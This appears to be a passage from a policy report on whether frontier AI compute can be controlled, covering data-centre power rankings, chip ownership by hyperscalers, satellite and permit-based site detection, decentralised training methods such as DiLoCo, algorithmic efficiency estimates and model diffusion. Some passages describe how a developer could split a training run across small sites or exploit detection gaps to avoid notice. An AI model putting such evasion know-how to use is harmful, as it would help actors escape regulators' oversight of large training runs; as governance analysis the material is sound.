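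Ranking sites by electrical power gives a different order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated that November, lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the top two could be wrong, because about a fifth of these estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for the full cost of a site, Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion, whereas the hardware for the largest training run in 2018 cost a few million dollars.

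By a rough calculation, few sites can do the largest training runs. The calculation assumes that chips achieve a third of their top speed, as OpenAI assumed in 2018, and that the run uses 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes most frontier runs do. Training GPT-4 in 100 days would then take just under 4,000 H100s, and training Grok 4 would take about 90,000. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take about 900,000. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, only Colossus 2 and Abilene are that large, though New Carlisle could finish the run in about 110 days.

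### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts five "hyperscalers", the companies that run the most data centres, in the United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around five million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the five together owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling.

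To get these shares, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the data exclude smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The data also do not show where chips are located, and a significant minority of the chips belong to a group labelled "Other". The H100 conversion uses each chip's rated speed, which can overstate the computing power of a chip that performs badly in practice.

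Counting by location gives China a larger share. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a chart based on a different Epoch AI dataset, puts 77.6 per cent of capacity in the United States and 10.8 per cent in China. It includes only 482 of 786 computer clusters, those whose location and performance are known, so it is probably the weaker guide. Other countries have a small share by either method. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that the United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models.

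OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Epoch AI therefore separately estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in thousands of H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
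| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI thinks that about 16 million were operating worldwide, which would give the five a little under 40 per cent. The rest runs other companies' models and recommendation systems for advertising and social media, among other things. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of it, so frontier training is more concentrated than the hardware it needs. But most of that hardware belongs to the same five hyperscalers, so a government that wanted to stop the newcomer would know which companies to contact.

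### Counting the frontier developers

The number of organisations that can train frontier models depends on how much computing power a model must use to count as one. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and 22 more that might have reached that threshold. The 33 models came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

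The largest run on the list was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only five of the twelve developers had a model estimated at a tenth of that or more, and they are the five in the table above. Meta's place among them depends on a preliminary estimate for a model that was still in training.

Five is probably a slight undercount for 2026. Epoch AI doesn't know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own models, and either could afford a frontier run. One or two Chinese companies might also count. Even a generous count would come to about ten organisations, all very large or backed by very large investors. The claim that many can afford to work at the frontier, which was doubtful in 2018, is now false. A government could easily license ten companies, at least those on its own territory.

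### What outsiders can see

The largest AI development sites now need a great deal of visible infrastructure, whereas Scherer thought AI development would be hard to find because it needed so little. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre projects of over 100 megawatts that companies have publicly announced since early 2021.

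Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, an announcement or a rumour, then searches satellite images of the area. Three features help tell an AI data centre from a warehouse. Its chips give off so much heat that rows of cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like ones Amazon had built in Indiana.

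Satellite images taken over several months show construction progress. Free images from a European satellite show land clearing and new roofs, and sharper commercial images let the researchers count the cooling units and the fans on each. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers can use. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two fans each, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

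Permits are a rich source of information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American developer normally has to apply for a permit to run them, and the application may give the number of generators, the address and the owner. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. It settled on 147.

These methods can produce large errors. Epoch AI's researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

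In November 2025 Epoch AI, a small non-profit, tracked 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, although the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. It used public documents and purchased photographs. A government could also demand electricity records and customer lists.

Small sites are the main gap in detection. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, because smaller ones are harder to find. On chips as efficient as those at Abilene, a training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 70 megawatts if it took 100 days, or about 20 if it took a year. The largest new runs are therefore hard to hide, but a run that would have been the world's largest in 2025 might already fit into a building that researchers would overlook.

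Much of the evidence also comes from companies that have no reason to hide their data centres. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Permits may not be online outside the United States, and substations in China are often enclosed in their own buildings. Someone trying to conceal a site could exploit all of this, though Epoch AI expects that more powerful chips will make visible cooling harder to avoid.

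Photographs of a data centre do not show what its computers are doing, or for whom. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of its Memphis sites, to its competitor Anthropic. A satellite could not have detected the change of user, and such arrangements are often secret. Scherer's point about visibility still holds in a narrower form. Outsiders can find most of the very large sites, but they need the owner's cooperation, or the power to compel it, to learn what is running there.

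### Whether the small group will last

A defender of the premise could reply that each generation of AI has looked exclusive for a few years and then become common. The counts partly support this. By 2017, two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP, both from DeepMind, and Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists 127 by 2024. Grok 3 was the first to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to match an old frontier.

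The frontier advances while older abilities spread. By the time a hundred models had been trained with more computing power than AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs used more than a hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero had. A policy meant to delay new abilities needs to control only the developers at the frontier, so the spread of older ones does not defeat it.

The leaders may pull further ahead. In 2025 OpenAI and probably Anthropic increased their computing power about fourfold, while the world's total tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20 per cent of the total and these growth rates continue. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. This is not a forecast. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and may not keep rising so fast. If the leaders' growth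 slowed, others would have time to catch up.

Anyone with billions of dollars and access to Nvidia's chips can join the group quickly, but few have both. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by September 2024 it had a site with 100,000 H100s. It released Grok 3 in February 2025. Less wealthy entrants have not kept up. The start-up Inflection reported a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and Mistral reached about twice that, but Epoch AI's list has nothing from either on the scale of Grok 3.

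The idea that the group's size reflects spending choices is more plausible. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting money into experiments instead of ever larger runs. Anyone who counted only the biggest runs would have thought OpenAI was falling behind while its total computing power was quadrupling. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could each start a much larger run by taking chips from other work, so a regulator should probably watch everyone who controls many chips. That would include some cloud companies as well as the developers, but no colleges.

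Chinese laboratories are the hardest case for control, since American regulators cannot license them. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu were the three Chinese developers on the list of twelve. The largest Chinese training run with a compute estimate, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, used less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute. In late 2026 Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

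Seven per cent is still a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used earlier, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in a little under four months, whereas Colossus 2 would take about eight days. Real performance would probably be worse, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's at Horinger, they would equal about 36,000 H100s.

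China therefore adds a few developers who can probably repeat the largest known training run of 2025 but would struggle to match much larger ones at a single site of their own. Their models are closer to the leading models than you would expect from their hardware. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run, as "not too far behind in quality".

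## Whether scattered computers can replace a large data centre

If people could spread a frontier training run over ordinary machines in many places, the premise that computing power is too widespread to control would mostly hold. Consumer cards are easy to buy, thousands of owners could share the cost, and there would be no giant building to photograph. Researchers call this decentralised training, and it has worked on a small scale. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server over three months.

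### Why chips need fast connections

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of examples. It uses these examples to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. They cannot start the next batch until the average arrives. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second.

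Data centres have special wiring to move data quickly between chips and between servers. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, or less than a hundredth of a gigabyte.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long computers on home internet connections would spend exchanging data to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving 32 bits for every parameter would take about eight days at home upload speed. The training run needed about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years.

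Unreliable machines are another problem, because one failed chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. A run that relied on volunteers who switch off their computers at night would be interrupted far more often.

### How to train with less communication

Most current methods build on one from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication", tested on small language models. It works like this:

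1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, typically 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences, use the result to update the shared model, and begin again from the new copy.

With eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, this method cut communication by a factor of 500. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained with the same computation but with gradients exchanged at every step. The same reduction would shorten the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten.

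Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each difference into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32. Sending one number in 64 at that size shrank the total by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. Each site recorded what it had left out and added it to later messages. Together with 500 steps between exchanges, this would reduce transmission in the DeepSeek example to about four weeks. Nobody has shown that a model of that size would still learn well under both measures, and Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, not every 500.

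Sites can also keep training while they exchange data. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, sending one part of the model at a time. In a simulation, links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second kept the chips busy 95 per cent of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second to do the same. Two company data centres can easily have a link of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, but that is at least 16 times faster than a typical home upload.

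These methods reduce model quality somewhat, and the reduction grows with the number of sites. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training at several model sizes in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies training separately, the prediction error was 3.9 per cent higher than under ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but 1.1 per cent higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than under ordinary training.

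Small differences in error matter because removing them takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the same penalty recurred with every eightfold increase in sites, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight sites, and it could be too pessimistic because the penalty shrinks as models grow. But in the 2023 experiments, going from eight sites to 64 used eight times as much computation and barely improved the model.

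DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out sites with only a single gaming card. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, instead splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers, and the data pass from machine to machine over the internet. The company compresses the data sent between machines about a hundredfold. Its software sends more work to faster machines and routes around any that disconnect.

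### How many gaming cards a frontier run would need

Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, at 165.2 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If training used 30 per cent of that speed, the card would do about 5 × 10¹³ useful FLOP a second, or 3.9 × 10²⁰ in 90 days. Completing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, in that time would take 1.3 million cards. Using the RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, which Nvidia rates at 209.5 trillion, would reduce the number by about a fifth.

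| Utilisation | RTX 4090s for 90 days | RTX 5090s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 970,000 | 770,000 |
| 30 per cent | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 20 per cent | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 per cent | 3.9 million | 3.1 million |

The results Pluralis reported for its 2026 run imply that its machines achieved about 22 per cent of their combined rated speed. At that efficiency, it would take 1.8 million RTX 4090s. Using 8-bit numbers would double the card's speed and halve these totals.

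Each card also has too little memory to train a large model alone. Training commonly takes 12 bytes per parameter to store the parameter and the running averages used to adjust it, so the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090 are enough for about two billion parameters. Holding one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 335 cards. Under DiLoCo, those cards would need fast links to one another, and 335 gaming cards wired together in one room are a small data centre. The 1.3 million cards would form about 3,900 such groups. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that with that many groups, the run would need about five times as much computation and would take 450 days instead of 90.

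The electricity would also be expensive. At 450 watts each, 1.3 million cards would draw about 580 megawatts, not counting the rest of the computers they run in. Even with 8-bit numbers, the run would use nearly four times as much electricity as a modern data centre doing the same work. Nobody who could afford a data centre would choose this method unless they wanted to hide what they were doing.

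The run would still be physically possible, since people own millions of gaming cards. But an organiser would have to recruit well over a million owners of the most expensive models and keep their machines on for months.

### The largest runs so far

Developers have trained several sizeable models over the internet. For models of this kind, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The table uses this estimate to compare each model's training compute with Grok 4's. Lidin and colleagues give the figures for the two earlier models, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience.

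| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers, with 112 H100s | 8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight B200s | 1,000 |
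| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer cards | 19,000 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these training runs by compute. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B also lost little time to communication, with its chips computing for about 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1.

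0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims an earlier record. It says that in July 2025 it trained a model of 107 billion parameters over ordinary one-gigabit connections, using technology developed with China Mobile. But the computing power used in training also depends on the amount of data, so the parameter count alone doesn't show which run used more.

Covenant-72B is weaker evidence for the premise than its open membership suggests. Anyone with a server containing eight of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips could join, and at least 70 participants did so over the run. The 20 participants active at any one time had at least 160 such chips between them. Pluralis-8B is much closer to McGinnis's garage, but it is also by far the furthest from the frontier. Its consumer machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the company measured 63 per cent of the efficiency of an H100 data centre.

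### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. More recent growth looks slower: the compute used in the largest decentralised run grew eightfold in the fifteen months or so between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is roughly fivefold a year, about the same as for frontier runs, and at that rate decentralised runs would never catch up. However, two runs are too few to establish a trend.

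Gathering enough machines seems a bigger obstacle for such projects than getting the methods to work. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about a 300th of what a frontier data centre could do. That estimate may be too high. Lidin and colleagues had each participant process about 12 million tokens per 21-minute round, which works out to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second in total for an average of 17 contributors. A frontier data centre would then be more than 4,000 times as fast as the network.

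To estimate how large a scattered training run could get, Epoch AI looked at the largest scattered computing projects outside AI. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. In 100 days, a network that fast could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches GPT-4's but is a twenty-fifth the size of Grok 4's. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt data centre and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, so this comparison only shows how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them. Covenant-72B also paid its participants, through a blockchain.

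Idle hardware could also supply computing power. By Epoch AI's count, even the largest site in late 2025 held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But the five hyperscalers own most of the total and would have to agree to lend it. Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

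### What a watch on large sites would miss

Controls on large data centres can't stop training runs small enough for volunteers to carry out on scattered computers. In 2026 volunteer projects could manage around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and a network as popular as Folding@home might reach the amount used for GPT-4. A government that wanted to stop anyone from training models of this size would need something other than a register of large data centres. If it wanted only to delay the most advanced models, it could probably ignore volunteer projects for some years.

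Projects that train models on scattered computers also depend on organisers and shared services. Pluralis runs the service that admits machines to its network, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage. A government could shut down either service, although others could copy the methods, since Pluralis has published its code. It would be difficult to keep a project secret if it had to recruit a million strangers.

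Large companies can also use these techniques to link several of their own data centres, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would average over 800 megawatts, so observers could find them all. But a rule that measured each site separately would underestimate the size of the run, so regulators would need to add up all the computing power one developer used.

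In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. This is easier to spread across many locations than the rest of training, because a machine that only generates attempts needs a recent copy of the model but doesn't have to exchange gradients. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used over 800 machines to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters, and generating attempts took four times as much computing power as the training itself. As developers rely more on this kind of training, less of their work has to happen in one place.

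The more serious gap is that a company or state could split a run among a few medium-sized sites to avoid notice. A 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would need 70 megawatts at a single site. Splitting it among eight sites would raise the total to 105 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the losses. Each site would then need about 13 megawatts, far less than Epoch AI usually tracks. Nobody has publicly tested DiLoCo at this scale, but eight sites under one owner would avoid most of the difficulties of a volunteer network.

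Sales records are more likely than satellite images to reveal such a run, because the owner would need about 135,000 H100s or their equivalent. But those chips would make up less than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and could be hidden among the chips with no known large owner.

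## How know-how spreads and what it does to the computing power needed

As training methods improve, a secret developer would have fewer chips to hide, and other developers usually learn the better methods before long. The claim that know-how spreads freely has held up better since 2018 than the other parts of the diffuse-compute premise, although the leading companies publish much less now than they did then.

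### How methods and models leave the companies that made them

Some of the biggest ideas spread through published papers that anyone could read for free. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an analysis in which these two advances account for most of the efficiency gained since the LSTM, an older network design. Companies have since become more secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023.

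They thought that by then efficiency improvements spread mainly through staff who changed employers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how quickly training methods were improving. Tom Brown co-wrote it while at OpenAI, and a year later he co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Arthur Mensch, one of the Chinchilla researchers, left DeepMind and co-founded Mistral, which by mid-2025 was one of the twelve developers known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

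A developer that releases a model's weights gives away the result of the training run. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the full weights by the end of the month. People who download the weights don't need to know how to train a model, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

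Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and was trained with 3 per cent as much compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its own models to improve six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. An outsider can also distil a closed model by collecting its answers, though the developer's terms usually forbid this. OpenAI said in the same month that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but it gave few details.

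Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because successful thefts may never be discovered. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. The best-known leak of model weights is probably Meta's first Llama model. Meta offered it only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it online about a week later.

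Someone who learns a method from a paper or a new employee still needs chips to use it, while someone who gets a copy of a model's weights has the ability with the training already done. Controlling chips is therefore far more effective against the spread of methods than against the spread of finished models.

### What DeepSeek's training costs included

DeepSeek's low costs persuaded many people that money and chips no longer mattered much. According to the company's December 2024 technical report, training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made to comply with the American export rules of the time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek then produced R1 by training V3 further to reason through a problem before answering. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, the company put the cost of that extra training at $294,000.

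The V3 report says that its cost figure covers only the official training run. The figure excludes earlier research, the experiments with architectures, algorithms and data that DeepSeek used to design the run, and salaries. It also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. The R1 figure excludes the cost of V3, the model that R1 was trained from. Together the two runs cost about $5.9 million.

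The fair comparison is with the few tens of millions of dollars that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final training run cost, rather than the billions that OpenAI spends each year on all its research.

V3 is still good evidence that methods had improved. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and did worse on most tests. A sixfold fall in 21 months is a factor of about 2.8 per year. The true rate was probably higher, since V3 was the better model, but the GPT-4 estimate is imprecise.

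### How fast the compute for a fixed ability falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If it improves by a factor of g each year, and a model takes C₀ FLOP to train today, then an equally able model will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Everything depends on g. Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement with AlexNet. By 2019 developers could match its accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times less compute than in 2012, which makes g about 1.7. Moore's law would have made computing 11 times cheaper over the same seven years.

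Estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that g was about 3, the figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Epoch AI researchers, estimates about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range from 16 to 60. Its author is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

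The table applies three of these rates to a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. That run would need about 90,000 H100s for 100 days, on the same assumptions about chip speed as before. The last column shows how long the requirement would take to fall a thousandfold, to roughly the computing power used by the volunteers behind Covenant-72B.

| Yearly gain (g) | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for 100 days | Years until a thousandth is enough |
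|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2,400 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 340 | 2.5 |

Matching Grok 4 after two years would still take a substantial data centre at the slowest of these rates, but only a few dozen servers at the fastest. The cost falls even faster, because chips also get cheaper for a given speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts that improvement at about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a g of 3, this would cut the cost about fifteenfold in two years.

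A government that watches only large runs would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold to catch everyone training to a given ability. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁵ at the slowest rate and to 4 × 10²³ at the fastest. The lower of these would cover the larger volunteer projects.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The three studies measure slightly different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, in models from 2012 to 2023. It leaves out post-training, when developers later teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from post-training, so 3 is probably too low for today's models.

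Ho, Denain and colleagues used test results instead. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods, they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in training compute but share the same methods and data. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units. Leading models had also been gaining 0.297 units a year that growth in compute could not explain. Matching one year of that gain with compute alone would take e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six times as much compute.

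The 0.168 is the weak point of this calculation because it comes from only three families of four models each. The first two Llama families gave yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold. If compute adds less capability than the researchers think, better methods must have contributed more, and the estimate rises sharply. Across the families, the uncertainty ranges from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

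The MIRI post uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, it finds the least compute that any model had needed to reach that score by each date, and fits a line to the points. The slope of each line gives an estimate of the yearly gain, meaning how many times less compute is needed after a year. The estimates range from about 2 to about 30,000, with a median of 16 and an average of 57 when weighted by the author's confidence in each line. Overall, the author expected a gain of 20 in the coming year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2 and 200. A yearly gain of 2 would mean that a Grok 4-sized run needed a quarter of its compute after two years, while a yearly gain of 200 would put it within reach of the volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1.

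A reader objected that models such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had used a lot of compute inefficiently, so later developers could easily match them with less. The author removed both and got an average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. The reader accepted that these models did not explain the result, but still thought the method unreliable and suspected that developers had tuned newer models to do well on the tests. In practice the two disagreed little, since the reader also thought 3 was too low and offered a forecast for one particular score that implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year.

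The post measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Better methods may advance the frontier at a different rate, which nobody can observe directly. A follower has the advantage of knowing that the ability is possible, may have heard roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models to avoid counting that last advantage, which helps explain why their figure is lower.

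The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. A gain of ten times a year would make V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. The author thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. Some of the gain may also appear only in large training runs. In one experiment, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues, developers with little compute gain much less from a new method than the leaders do, and using a single value of g for everyone overstates how fast AI spreads.

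The essay's guess for g is 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and its author admits that the evidence is shoddy. A policy that works only if g is 3 would be a gamble, and so would giving up on chip controls because g might be 60.

### Why better methods also help the leaders

Pilz and colleagues explain why chips can still matter as training methods become more efficient. A more efficient method has an access effect, because more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, because everyone can train a better model with the compute they already have. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had already described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

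Suppose a large company can use 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, a smaller one 10²⁵ and a university group 10²³, and some new ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If methods improve threefold a year and everybody learns them immediately, the large company gets the ability after one year, the smaller one after about three and the university group after a little over seven. But by the time the university group gets it, the large company can train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the original methods. The company still has a thousand times the group's compute and has probably found several newer abilities.

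The example favours the followers, because in practice the leaders spend more each year and keep some of their methods secret. The gap between them and everyone else can therefore grow even while older abilities take less computing power. It closes mainly in tasks with a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so there is little to gain from a larger one. Nobody knows whether writing software or finding its security flaws has such a ceiling, or where it would be.

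The lag between closed and open models is a rough test of both effects. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at about four months, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Lags this short mean the access effect is strong and open release adds to it, since anyone who wants the older ability can download it.

The detailed results for Kimi K3 show that the performance effect matters too. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten. The evaluators also asked the models for working attacks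 on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. The strongest closed models took full control in about twenty cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

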